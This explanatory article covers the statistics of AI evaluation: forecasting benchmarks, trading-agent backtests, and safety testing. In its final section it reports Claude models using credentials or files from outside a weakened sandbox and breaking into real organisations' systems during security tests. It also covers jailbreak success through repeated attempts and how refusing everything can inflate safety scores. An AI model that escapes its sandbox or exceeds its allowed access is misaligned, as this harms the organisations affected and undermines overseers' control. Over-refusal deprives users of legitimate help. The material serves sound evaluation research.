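The superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and hardly any more of their questions had resolved. It fell because ForecastBench adds the average question difficulty back to each score, and that average rose by 37% as questions that had been harder for the market resolved. In the table below, the April figure for AI is the best AI market score at the time, and the August figure is Cassi's. The April differences from the market are calculated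 from the published scores.

| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average difficulty of market questions | 0.056 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters, difference from market | −0.017 | −0.017 |
| Superforecasters, published index | 80.3 | 75.6 |
| Leading AI, difference from market | +0.002 | −0.022 |
| Leading AI, published index | 75.8 | 76.6 |

A negative difference means a lower error than the market's. The leading AI score went from slightly worse than the market to clearly better on paper, but the published index rose by less than a point because the questions had also become harder. Comparing the superforecasters' 80.3 in April with Cassi's 76.6 in August would wrongly suggest that the humans were still ahead. Scores from the same day are comparable because ForecastBench adds the same average to all of them.

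The changing average also affects statements about relative error. In April, Good Judgment calculated from the index that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. With August's average difficulty, the same forecasts would give about 33%. Dominus recommends publishing the difference from the market, which doesn't change when other questions resolve.

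That difference still depends on which questions a forecaster happened to get. If the market price is 97% and the event happens, even a perfect forecast can beat the market by only 0.0009, while at a price of 50% it can do so by 0.25. About half of the market questions have a price within 5 points of 0 or 100%. Dominus found that the average entry did 0.035 better relative to the market where prices were least certain than where they were most certain. This is twice the superforecasters' lead, so an unusual mix of questions could have created that lead. It apparently didn't, since reweighting the human questions to match the general mix changed the lead only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

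### The market as a rival forecaster

Prophet Arena, a benchmark by Yang and colleagues, scores the market on the same questions as the models, so the comparison needs no adjustment for difficulty. Each model gets the same news and prices. On 1,367 events, three quarters of them in sport, the market had a Brier score of 0.187. GPT-5 was the best of 23 models with 0.184, and Grok 4 scored 0.189. Each figure has a 95% interval of about 0.006 either way. The market's score suggests that the questions were hard and that GPT-5 did well on them, although it had seen the market's price. Without that baseline, GPT-5's score might look poor, because always saying 50% scores 0.25.

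The baseline also shows how difficulty changes with time. Some models did better than the market long before an event was decided, but in the last hours the market reacted faster to news and became more accurate. Yang and colleagues therefore left out forecasts from the final three hours, when access to the latest news matters more than reasoning.

The paper also tests whether the forecasts would make money. For every contract, a simulated trader spent a dollar on whichever side was better value according to the model's forecast. Following GPT-5 lost money, returning 94 cents per dollar, but this was the best result among the five models the paper highlights. A lower Brier score than the market's doesn't guarantee a profit, partly because this trader bets a dollar even when the model's forecast is very close to the market price.

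Failing to beat the market doesn't mean that a forecaster adds nothing to it. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that did worse than the market on heavily traded questions, but combining its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone. The reason is an identity about the average of two forecasts:

Brier score of the average = average of the two Brier scores − ¼ × (difference between the forecasts)²

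Suppose the market averages 0.08 and the AI 0.09, and their forecasts typically differ by 20 percentage points. The average of their forecasts then scores 0.085 − 0.01, or 0.075, which is better than either. A system that copies the market price gains nothing from averaging, because the two forecasts are the same. Combining a system's forecasts with the market's is therefore another test of whether the system has information of its own.

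For dataset questions, a baseline can use past frequencies. Murphy combined these with market prices in a simple forecaster that uses no language model, and compared it with AI systems on 400 ForecastBench questions from autumn 2025. This baseline had a Brier Index of 69.9, and neither an earlier Cassi system nor xAI's Grok 4.20 was significantly better overall. Murphy's own system scored 73.3, a significant lead that came mainly from the dataset questions. Its 2.3-point lead on the market questions could have been luck. Murphy ran this system after the events had happened, with filters to block later information, while the competing AI systems had submitted their forecasts in advance. An audit found later information in 1.5% of the search results that passed the filters.

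### Humans and AI on the same questions

Metaculus holds a regular contest in which AI systems and ten professional forecasters answer the same questions. This avoids the two-year gap and the chain of linking models, though the professionals aren't Good Judgment superforecasters. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question. Their lead had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 in spring 2026.

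The p-value for the summer result was 0.935, which again doesn't show that the two were equal. It implies a standard error of about 3.2 points, so the data are consistent with anything from a human lead of 6.5 points to an AI lead of 6. That range excludes a lead as large as the professionals had in 2025. Individual professionals still took the top four places, ahead of every individual AI system.

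On 20 August 2026, AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) considers AI and the best human forecasters close, having written a year earlier that AI could not compete with them. De Neufville works with a company that had entered an AI system in an earlier cup. The Cup standings are better evidence of parity than the p-values from ForecastBench, because they don't depend on forecasts from 2024.

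The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with updated dataset questions. If the superforecasters answer the same questions as current AI systems, most of the extrapolation will become unnecessary. Good Judgment has warned that a round with the same design would only make the human baseline more recent, because the superforecasters would again work without teams or regular updates. No results had appeared by early December. Alexander (2026) wrote *The AI Forecasting Agenda* in November after talking with people at the institute, and still cited the July post as evidence that AI had caught up on ForecastBench.

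## Trading agents: skill, market exposure and luck

Developers judge a trading agent by how much money it makes. The agent puts prices and news into a prompt, uses a language model to choose what to buy and sell, and sends the orders to a broker or a simulator. Most published results come from backtests, in which the agent trades through a past period and is supposed to have no information from later dates. Its return depends on its choices, but also on how the market moved, on luck, and on whether any later information reached it.

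### Short tests with high returns

*TradingAgents* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated trading firm in which language models play analysts, a trader, risk managers and researchers who argue for and against each investment. In a backtest from January to March 2024, the system gained 26.6% on Apple, 24.4% on Google and 23.2% on Amazon. Buying and holding the same stocks would have returned −5.2%, 7.8% and 17.1%.

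A survey by Nguyen and Pham (2026), *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems*, attributes the results to a short period in which all three stocks rallied. But the original paper shows that Apple's stock fell, and its chart of the Apple trades includes bets on a falling price, so a rising market can't explain the Apple result.

A more serious problem is that the test lasted only three months, or about 60 trading days. Xiao and colleagues say a longer test would have been too expensive because each prediction took 11 calls to a language model and more than 20 uses of tools. The system's Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above the interest on cash divided by the volatility of returns, was between 5.6 and 8.2. The researchers consider anything above 3 excellent. They rechecked the calculation and attributed the high values to a period with few setbacks. The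 paper's annual returns also look wrong. It reports 30.5% a year for Apple, but the 26.6% gain over the three-month test would compound to 157% if repeated every quarter for a year.

*FinMem* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes a single agent that keeps annual reports in memory longer than daily news. The agent gained 23.3% on Microsoft between October 2022 and April 2023, compared with 14.7% for holding the stock. The researchers tried three risk settings and reported the one with the highest return over that same period, so the result includes a selection effect. This effect can be large, as the three settings returned 55%, −12% and −19% in a separate test on Tesla.

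Nguyen and Pham write that FinMem's 23% gain on Microsoft turned into a 22% loss when other researchers re-evaluated it under controlled conditions. They cite Li, Kim and colleagues (2026). *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* copied the 22% loss from a paper on FinCon, a later system by some of FinMem's creators. The FinCon paper's test ran two months longer than the one that produced the 23% gain, and holding Microsoft throughout the longer test would have gained 32.6%.

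The extra two months can't explain the reversal, because the agent would have had to lose 37% in that time to go from a 23% gain to a 22% loss, while Microsoft rose by about 9%. Most of the difference must come from a different run or set-up. When Li and colleagues ran FinMem themselves over the original six months, it lost 7.1% with GPT-4o-mini and gained 12.8% with GPT-4o, while holding the stock gained 21.2% by their calculation. The original agent had used GPT-4 Turbo, so this wasn't an exact replication. But with results this far apart on one stock, a single six-month return is weak evidence of skill.

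### Splitting a return into exposure and alpha

An agent that holds stocks earns some of the market's return without any skill. Economists estimate this part with a regression. The simplest version, which Li and colleagues used, has one factor:

R − R_f = α + β(R_m − R_f) + ε

R is the agent's return on a given day, R_f is the interest on cash and R_m is the market's return. The exposure β is how much the agent's return typically changes when the market's return changes by one point. Alpha (α) is the average return that this exposure doesn't explain, and ε is the rest of that day's return, which averages zero.

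Suppose cash pays 4% a year and the market returns 14%. An agent with a β of 0.6 should earn 4 + 0.6 × 10, or 10%. If it earns 12%, its alpha is 2%. A second agent, with a β of 1.5, should earn 19%, so if it earns 15%, its alpha is −4%. It made more money than the first agent but did worse for the market risk it took.

Groups of similar stocks also tend to rise and fall together. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Jackson Wang (2026) therefore uses four factors:

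R − R_f = α + β₁ × market + β₂ × size + β₃ × growth + β₄ × momentum + ε

The market factor is the return of SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies, minus the return on short-term government debt. Size is the return of small companies minus SPY's, and growth is the return of the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 minus SPY's. Momentum is the return of recent winners minus that of recent losers. An agent that holds a lot of technology stocks will have a high β₃, so it can earn high returns when those stocks do well without having a high alpha.

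Alpha can still include returns that don't come from stock picking. The regression fits one average exposure to the whole period, so if an agent sells most of its stocks just before a crash, much of the benefit goes into alpha. Alpha also depends on which factors the evaluator includes. If a strategy earns its return from a pattern that none of the factors captures, that return counts as alpha even if a simple rule could have earned it.

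### Twenty years instead of six months

Li and colleagues re-tested FinMem and a similar agent, FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024. Their framework, FINSABER, picks new stocks each year from the companies that were in the S&P 500 at the time, including some that later left the stock market. This reduces the survivorship bias that comes from testing on today's famous companies, which became famous by doing well.

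With five randomly chosen stocks a year, buying and holding returned 6.7% a year, FinAgent returned 4.5% and FinMem lost 0.1%. FinAgent did best on stocks that had recently risen, where it returned 14.0% a year, compared with 9.9% for holding them. But ARIMA, a decades-old statistical forecasting method, returned 13.3% on the same stocks. FinAgent's alpha on these stocks was 6.6%, with a p-value of 0.35, so it could easily have been luck. None of the reported alphas was significant.

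The agents also seemed to take risks at the wrong times. In years when the S&P 500 rose by at least 20%, holding stocks had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.61, compared with 0.12 for FinAgent and −0.19 for FinMem. In years when it fell by at least 20%, the averages were −0.28 for holding stocks, −0.38 for FinAgent and −0.97 for FinMem. The index rarely falls that far in a calendar year, so there is little evidence about such years. The agents traded each stock separately, and an agent that manages a whole portfolio might behave differently.

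### Ninety-one runs in three markets

Wang tested newer models on whole portfolios. The benchmark, rta-bench-1, covers a rising market from January to November 2026, the falling market of 2022, and 2020, when stocks crashed and then recovered. After every fifth trading day, the agent sees prices, technical indicators and headlines for 56 large US companies. It can hold up to ten of the stocks and keep the rest of its money in cash. Its orders go through at the next day's opening prices, with trading costs.

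Six models from four companies completed 91 runs. The models ranged from a small Llama model to mid-size commercial models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the study didn't test the strongest models of late 2026. The agents saw real company names and dates in some runs, and the benchmark hid them in others. The table compares the runs with hidden names to simple alternatives. The agents' average returns are calculated from Wang's list of runs.

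| | 2026 rally | 2022 falling market | 2020 crash and recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 fund (SPY) | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |
| All 56 stocks in equal amounts | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
| Trend-following rule | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| Agents' average return | +5.5% | −4.0% | +8.8% |
| Agents' average share of money in stocks | 57% | 44% | 49% |

The 56 stocks beat the index easily in 2020 because the list consists of companies that are large today. The agents and the trend-following rule chose from the same list, so all of them benefited from this hindsight.

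No run had a statistically significant alpha. The closest was 1.79 standard errors from zero, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Among 91 independent tests, four or five would normally cross that threshold by chance. But these runs shared the same three markets and many used the same model, so they provide much less evidence than 91 independent tests would. The average alpha was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%.

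In the median run, market and style exposures accounted for 78% of the return. This share is based on the size of each contribution, regardless of whether it raised or lowered the return. For example, if exposures added 6 points and alpha subtracted 2, the return would be 4 points and the exposures' share would be 6/(6 + 2), or 75%.

Luck also made a large difference. Two runs of the same model in the same period, differing only in the random seed, ended 5.2 points apart on average. If returns follow a bell curve, this implies a standard deviation of about 4.6 points for a single run. The best and worst of six equally good models, each run once, would then differ by about 12 points on average. The actual gap in 2026 was 8.7 points. Wang averaged several runs for half of the models, which should reduce the gap expected from luck, but 8.7 points could still be mostly luck.

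### Swapping in a random stock

A run produces only one return but often more than a hundred trades. Wang compared these trades with random ones. For each trade, the test keeps the day and whether it was a purchase or a sale, but replaces the stock with a random one from the same sector. It then calculates how the run's trades would have done over the next five trading days. Repeating this 1,000 times shows what percentage of the random versions the agent beat. Without skill, this percentage should average 50 over many runs.

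Suppose an agent buys a chipmaker that beats the market by 2% in a week. If other technology stocks beat the market by the same amount, choosing that company added nothing. The swap doesn't measure the benefit of choosing the right sector or day, because the random versions have the same sector and day.

On average, the agents beat 54% of the random versions. Seven of the 91 runs beat more than 95% of them, and six beat fewer than 5%, so unusually good and unusually bad runs were about equally common. Wang also replaced every stock in a portfolio with a random one, keeping the size of each holding. The agents beat 48% of these portfolios when the replacements came from the same sectors and 55% when they came from any sector, so the agents may have gained a little from choosing sectors.

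Comparing the agents' purchases with the index alone would have overstated their skill, because Wang's list contains companies that did well over the long term. Twenty trading days after a trade, the stocks the agents bought had beaten the index by 1.01% on average, and the stocks they sold had beaten it by 0.94%. The random replacements come from the same list, so the swap removes this advantage.

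Trading on news didn't help the agents either. The five models that traded regularly all favoured stocks with positive headlines, but positive news was almost unrelated to a stock's return over the following week. Two of the models earned about as much without any headlines. The average difference was 0.3 points, with a 95% interval from 3.4 points worse to 2.7 points better.

### Leaks from the future

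A backtest can overstate skill by giving the agent information that wasn't yet available. Suppose a company reports good earnings at 16:05, five minutes after the market closes. If the backtest matches news to prices by date, the agent can react to the report and still buy at the 16:00 price.

Wang measured the effect with a simple rule that buys a stock for one day after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. With headlines matched by date, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When it could use each headline only once it was published and traded at the next opening price, it lost 0.07% per trade. The difference came from 178 headlines published after the market closed, where the average result fell from a gain of 1.03% to a loss of 0.08%.

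The inflated result depends on trading at the old price. When the agents saw evening headlines early but still had to pay the next morning's price, their returns didn't improve measurably.

To check whether information from the future had leaked to the agent, Wang replaced all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones. If this changed anything the agent saw up to that day, there was a leak. The check caught all 48 leaks Wang planted, but only when the chosen days were ones on which the agent made decisions. With fixed days, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 runs.

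A model can also remember the test period from its training. Given no data, GPT-5.6 Luna guessed the direction of individual stocks' moves in 2022 correctly 75% of the time. Always guessing the more common direction would have been correct 53% of the time.

*From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which introduces the KTD-Fin benchmark, reports such memories in one model's explanations. With real names visible, the model justified buying a Chinese chipmaker partly by citing a price jump on 18 October, a date that wasn't in the data it could see. KTD-Fin can hide both names and dates. When ten models tried to work them out, the best identified both the stock and its approximate date only 1.5% of the time.

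Neither study shows that memory made its agents more money. In Wang's test, showing real names raised returns by 1.3 points on average, but the agents also took more market exposure. In KTD-Fin, the one model tested both ways lost 2.1% with real names and dates and 1.8% without them. Memory may have helped more in other backtests, and Nguyen and Pham note that FinMem's test did not control for it.

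Live trading avoids both kinds of leak, as ForecastBench does. But the live contest LiveTradeBench lasted only 50 days, and models released later can't trade live on those days.

### Years of data needed

In Wang's study, the alpha of a typical run had a standard error of 7.2% after one year. An agent would therefore need an alpha of about 14% to pass the usual significance test. More years would help, but only slowly:

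standard error after T years = 7.2% / √T

An alpha of 5% a year equals 1.96 standard errors when T is (1.96 × 7.2/5)², or about eight years. An agent with a true alpha of 5% would then have only a 50% chance of passing, because luck is as likely to lower its measured alpha as to raise it. As in the comparison of coding agents, an 80% chance requires the true alpha to equal 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96.

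| True alpha per year | Even chance of detection | 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | 102 years |
| 5% | 8 years | 16 years |
| 10% | 2 years | 4 years |

Few developers would keep the same model running for eight years. More runs over the same year can't replace more years, because every run would cover the same price movements.

The lack of any significant alpha in 91 runs therefore doesn't prove that the agents had no skill. Most one-year tests would miss a 5% alpha, even though it would be very valuable to an investor. The average over all the runs is stronger evidence, because its interval reaches only 0.1% above zero. But that average could hide one good model among several poor ones. The interval may also be too narrow, since Wang calculated it by resampling 18 combinations of model and period that shared only three markets. The estimates are also unstable. With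 names hidden, GPT-5.6 Luna's average alpha was 3.5% a year in 2026 and −8.4% in 2020.

### Ranking by selection instead of return

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues separated stock picking from exposure in a different way. Ten models traded the 300 companies in a leading Chinese share index from January 2024 to April 2026, with names and dates hidden. For each day, the researchers fitted an equation to the returns of all the stocks:

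return of a stock = common return + style effects + remainder

The common return is the same for every stock. The style effects come from nine characteristics, such as volatility and recent gains, and the remainder is specific to each stock. An agent's selection alpha is the sum of the remainders of the stocks it held, weighted by how much it held in each. The table shows six of the ten agents, with the parts of their returns in percentage points.

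| Agent | Total return | Market | Style | Selection | Sum of parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.3% | 41.8 | 29.2 | −0.7 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61.3% | 40.0 | 11.8 | −14.9 | 36.9 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 61.0% | 42.5 | 15.5 | −4.7 | 53.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 58.8% | 35.0 | 16.6 | +0.2 | 51.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.3% | 29.6 | 26.4 | −7.4 | 48.6 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | 32.1 | 22.0 | −77.8 | −23.7 |

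In the table, all five agents with positive returns beat the index, which gained 36.9%, but only Claude Opus 4.7 had a positive selection alpha. Ranking the ten agents by selection alpha moves it from fourth to first and GPT-5.5 from second to sixth. The bottom four stay in the same order.

Part of GPT-5.5's fall in rank arises because the total return is a median over several runs, while its parts are averages. Adding up the parts already puts GPT-5.5 fifth, before selection is considered separately. The order of the top models by selection is also uncertain. If these alphas were as noisy as those in Wang's study, each would have a standard error of about 11 points over the period, far more than the 0.9-point gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Qwen3.6-Plus. Kimi-K2.6's −77.8 is much too far below zero to be explained by noise of that size.

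The two studies' shares of return aren't directly comparable, because KTD-Fin keeps the signs of the parts that make up the return and Wang's method ignores them. In KTD-Fin, GPT-5.5's exposures contributed 51.8 points and everything else contributed −14.9, for a return of 36.9, so the exposures' share was 140%. Wang's method would put that share at 51.8/(51.8 + 14.9), or 78%. The match with Wang's median is a coincidence.

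The studies also treat timing differently. KTD-Fin uses the agent's actual holdings on each day, so if an agent sells its stocks before a crash, the benefit appears in the market column. Wang's regression would count much of that benefit as alpha.

### Is holding cash a skill?

All six models in Wang's study lost less than the index in 2022 because they chose to hold less stock. That choice deserves some credit, but an agent that always keeps half its money in cash will also lose less whenever the market falls, without predicting the fall. A fair baseline is a fixed mix of cash and stocks with the same average share in stocks as the agent.

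In 2022, the agents had 44% of their money in stocks on average and lost 4.0%. A fixed mix with the same share in the 56 stocks would have lost about 5.5%, though interest on the cash would have narrowed this small difference. In 2026, the fixed mix would have gained about 6.5%, compared with the agents' 5.5%. In 2020, it would have gained about 20%, more than twice the agents' 8.8%.

The agents timed the 2020 crash badly. They had 69% of their money in stocks when the market peaked on 19 February and only 14% when it reached its low on 23 March. Selling as prices fell limited their losses. In one comparison, two of the models lost 16.6% between those dates, about half as much as the index. An evaluation that ended in March would have made this look like skill. But the agents still had only 42% in stocks at the end of June, after most of the recovery. Good timing would have meant holding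 more cash before the crash than after it, and the agents did the opposite. This is only one crash, although FinMem and FinAgent also seemed to take risks at the wrong times in the twenty-year test.

In another experiment, a simple instruction could reproduce the benefit of holding cash. Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to always keep at least half its money in cash, which raised its return by 24.3 points in 2022 and lowered it by 24.8 points in 2020, compared with the ordinary prompt. A separate instruction to hold 30% in cash when markets looked uncertain reduced the share of its money in stocks by 30 points. The agents followed such rules much more reliably than they picked stocks, so Wang recommends that developers set the cash limits themselves instead of leaving market timing to the model.

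## Safety tests: when a lower failure rate means a safer model

A safety test measures how often an AI system does something it shouldn't, such as helping with a crime or using files it has no permission to use. A lower failure rate doesn't always mean a safer model, because the rate depends on the prompts, the number of attempts, the grader and luck as well as the model's safety.

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes it as the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, which adds strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. One safety test placed the model in a sealed-off computing environment (a sandbox) that Anthropic had deliberately weakened. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used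 credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for the earlier Claude Mythos 5.

About 20 independent scenarios per model would usually be enough to detect a gap as large as the one between 39% and 3.1%. For two failure rates p₁ and p₂, the number of scenarios each model needs is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

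With failure rates of 3.1% and 3.3%, this comes to about 120,000 scenarios per model. If each model faced 1,000 scenarios, the difference would have a standard error of 0.8 points, four times the gap. Giving both models the same scenarios would reduce the number needed, to about 39,000 if their results differed on only 2% of them. But many of those scenarios would probably resemble one another, which would raise the number again. The test therefore shows a large improvement on Mythos 5 but can't rank the two newer models.

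### Rare failures and repeated attempts

If a model fails with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of failing at least once in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

A model that fails 1% of the time has a 63% chance of failing at least once in 100 attempts. At a 3.1% failure rate, the chance of at least one failure reaches 50% after about 22 attempts.

A model that never fails in a test may still have a failure rate well above zero. If the model fails each attempt independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives about 3/n, the upper limit on the failure rate at the usual 95% confidence level. After 300 attempts without a failure, the true rate could still be 1%, which would give the model a 63% chance of failing at least once in the next 100 attempts. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would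 take about three million attempts without a failure.

An evaluator should count only attempts in which the model had a chance to fail. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. Anthropic found three of them among roughly 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have had internet access, and the fourth in a set that this search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and no others as serious. The first search therefore found one incident per 47,000 transcripts, and the larger search found one per 120 million. The lower rate doesn't show that the models were safer, because fewer than 2% of the transcripts in the larger search had any sign of internet access.

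### The average prompt and the worst one

Suppose model G has a 1% chance of failing each time it answers a prompt, while model H always fails on one prompt in 100 and never on the others. With one attempt per prompt, both fail 1% of the time on average. If the evaluator makes 100 attempts at each prompt and counts the prompts with at least one failure, G fails on about 63% of prompts and H still fails on 1%.

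The average failure rate is the right measure for typical use. If the test has the same mix of prompts as real use, G and H would each fail about 10,000 times in a million ordinary conversations.

A determined adversary searches for prompts that make a model fail rather than picking them at random, and one who finds a prompt on which H always fails can use it every time. Suppose a model fails 90% of the time on one prompt and 0.1% of the time on each of 999 others. Its average failure rate is 0.19%, but an adversary who knows the weak prompt can make it fail 90% of the time. Safety against such an adversary therefore depends on the highest failure rate they could reach with as many attempts as they can make.

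The worst case is much harder to measure than the average. A random sample will probably miss a rare prompt that makes the model fail, and the 3/n bound covers only prompts drawn the same way as the test prompts. Evaluators therefore have to search for prompts that cause failures. A search can prove that a weakness exists, but it can't set an upper limit on the worst case, because a more skilled adversary might find a prompt that the evaluators missed.

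Picking the worst result also creates a selection effect. If an evaluator tries 1,000 prompts ten times each and the model has a 1% failure rate on each prompt, the model will fail at least twice on about four of them by chance. The worst prompt will then appear to have a failure rate of 20% or more until the evaluator tests it again.

### Comparing attack success rates

Evaluators who try to make a model misbehave usually report an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which they got the model to comply. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing these rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and the test must measure those quantities accurately. A medical trial would break the first condition if it compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the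 old one.

A published comparison of two attack methods has a similar mismatch. It reported success rates of 89% and 31%, but the first method had 392 answers to choose from for each request, while the second had one. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 independent attempts succeeds is about 98%. The first method may still be better, but we can't tell from these figures.

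Repeating a plain request can seem about as effective as using a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 plain requests from another study and gave each one to a small Llama 2 model 50 times. The model complied at least once with 83% of them. The original study reported 31% for a single attempt, and 88% for the best of 17 attack methods with about 50 attempts. The two studies used different graders, so the comparison is rough. But most of the 17 methods scored below 60% on this model, so a new method should have to beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

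The difference between G and H also appears in real models. Under most of the settings tested, about 20% of requests succeeded on a single attempt. The share that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts varied much more, because some settings gave many requests a small chance of success where others gave them almost none. Two models with equal single-attempt rates can therefore differ greatly in how likely they are to fail when someone keeps trying.

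The requests also have to be harmful. One of the 160 was a question about how to use adult dating apps successfully. The researchers judged that answering the ten requests about political activities would clearly break OpenAI's rules in one case, might break them in seven and clearly wouldn't in two. A model that answers such questions gets a high failure rate without doing much wrong.

### Graders of harmful answers

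A language model usually decides whether an answer is harmful. If the true failure rate is α, the measured rate will on average be

measured rate = (share of harmful answers flagged) × α + (share of harmless answers flagged) × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both give harmful answers 50% of the time, and a grader judges each system's answers with 80% accuracy. The grader flags 76% of harmful and 16% of harmless answers from the first system, which gives a measured rate of 46%. It flags 90% and 30% from the second, which gives 60%. The measured rates differ because the grader misses more harmful answers from the first system and wrongly flags more harmless answers from the second. Evaluators should therefore report how often the grader makes each kind of error for every system they compare.

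Wrongly flagged answers matter most when failures are rare. Suppose a model gives harmful answers 1% of the time, and the grader flags 90% of harmful answers and 2% of harmless ones. The measured failure rate is 2.9%, and about two thirds of the flagged answers are harmless. The problem grows with repeated attempts. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, a perfectly safe model has a 63% chance of appearing to fail at least once in 100 attempts.

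*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four automatic graders with human judgement. The researchers put 100 harmful requests to four open-weight models using five attack methods. People then rated 6,642 answers that a separate grader had labelled harmful, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 or more counted as harmful. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 (22%) were harmful, so the separate grader was wrong about nearly four in five. The paper's text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless answers.

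On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the four graders did only slightly better than a coin flip on average. One was right 45% of the time on a Llama model's answers to plain requests and 58% of the time on a Gemma model's. Making a grader stricter or more lenient would not have helped much, because its scores hardly separated harmful answers from harmless ones. Using a panel of graders would not have helped much either, because the graders sometimes agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong.

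People rated only answers that another grader had already flagged, which left out most of the obvious refusals. The graders' accuracy across all answers could therefore be much higher than these figures. If 95% of all answers were refusals that every grader recognised, a grader with 55% accuracy on the rest would be right about 98% of the time overall. This may be partly why earlier studies found such high agreement with people. But the success rate depends on the flagged answers, so comparing attacks requires a grader that is accurate on those.

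A separate grader flagged answers as harmful, and the researchers corrected each attack's success rate by multiplying it by the share of flagged answers that were really harmful. In one comparison, the attack with the highest measured rate had the lowest corrected rate. The correction can only lower a rate, and it can't account for harmful answers that the grader missed, because nobody rated the unflagged answers.

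Measuring a grader's errors requires answers whose correct marks are known. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) shows that a common reliability coefficient can't replace those marks. On one set of science answers, the coefficient was 0.52 both for a language model's marks and for the correct marks. Comparing the two sets of marks showed that the model gave credit for 10.4% of the points missing from the answers and denied credit for only 0.1% of the points present.

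### Refusing more and being safer

A model can lower its failure rate on harmful requests by refusing more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* examines this trade-off using answers from 192 models to 5,255 questions in eight benchmarks. It treats a safe answer as a correct one, so a harmful request is "difficult" if only the most cautious models refuse it.

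The researchers dropped 188 questions that had no valid answers or on which all the models got the same result. Such questions can't separate models, but a question that every model fails may still reveal a serious danger. Among the remaining questions, discrimination (how sharply a question separates models) varied about tenfold within each benchmark. The Rasch model, which assumes that all questions discriminate equally, fitted none of the benchmarks.

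Knowing each question's difficulty and discrimination makes shorter tests possible. On three of the benchmarks, a test of about ten questions, chosen one at a time to suit the model, estimated the full score with 18 to 34% less error than ten random questions did. The advantage shrank as tests grew longer, and with 50 questions, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

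The researchers then looked for latent factors, meaning underlying traits that would explain why models do well on some benchmarks and badly on others. A single "safety" factor explained 47% of the variance in the models' abilities. Three factors, which the researchers named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, which both reward refusing harmful requests, correlated at 0.89. Both correlated at about −0.7 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful.

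An average over the benchmarks hides this conflict. Five of the eight consist of harmful requests and one of harmless requests. On these six, a model that refused everything would average 83% and look safer than a model that handled 80% of both kinds correctly, because most of the benchmarks test only harmful requests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports a milder case of the same trade-off. Of the models tested as agents, Opus 5.5 helped with legitimate and dual-use security tasks at the highest rate but refused malicious requests at the lowest rate.

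A single benchmark can also measure a mix of abilities. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit research institute Ai2, analysed 100 models' answers to more than 34,000 questions from ten safety benchmarks and six reasoning benchmarks. It estimates each model's level on several abilities and how much each question depends on each ability. Without using any information about the benchmarks' purposes, it found two main abilities, safety and general reasoning. The table shows how strongly scores on some of the benchmarks correlated with each ability, regardless of whether the correlation was positive or negative.

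| Benchmark | General reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak (harmful and harmless prompts) | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| XSTest (harmful and harmless prompts) | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ (social stereotypes) | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP (dangerous knowledge) | 0.89 | 0.21 |

WildJailbreak's harmful prompts mostly measured safety, but scores on its harmless prompts were more closely related to general reasoning. Only 250 of its 2,250 prompts are harmless, so a model that refused everything would score 89%. Separate scores for the two groups would reveal this problem, as with the do-nothing agent on τ-bench. On WMDP, a model scores well by not providing dangerous knowledge, so a weak model can look safe because it knows little, and models with better reasoning tended to get lower scores.

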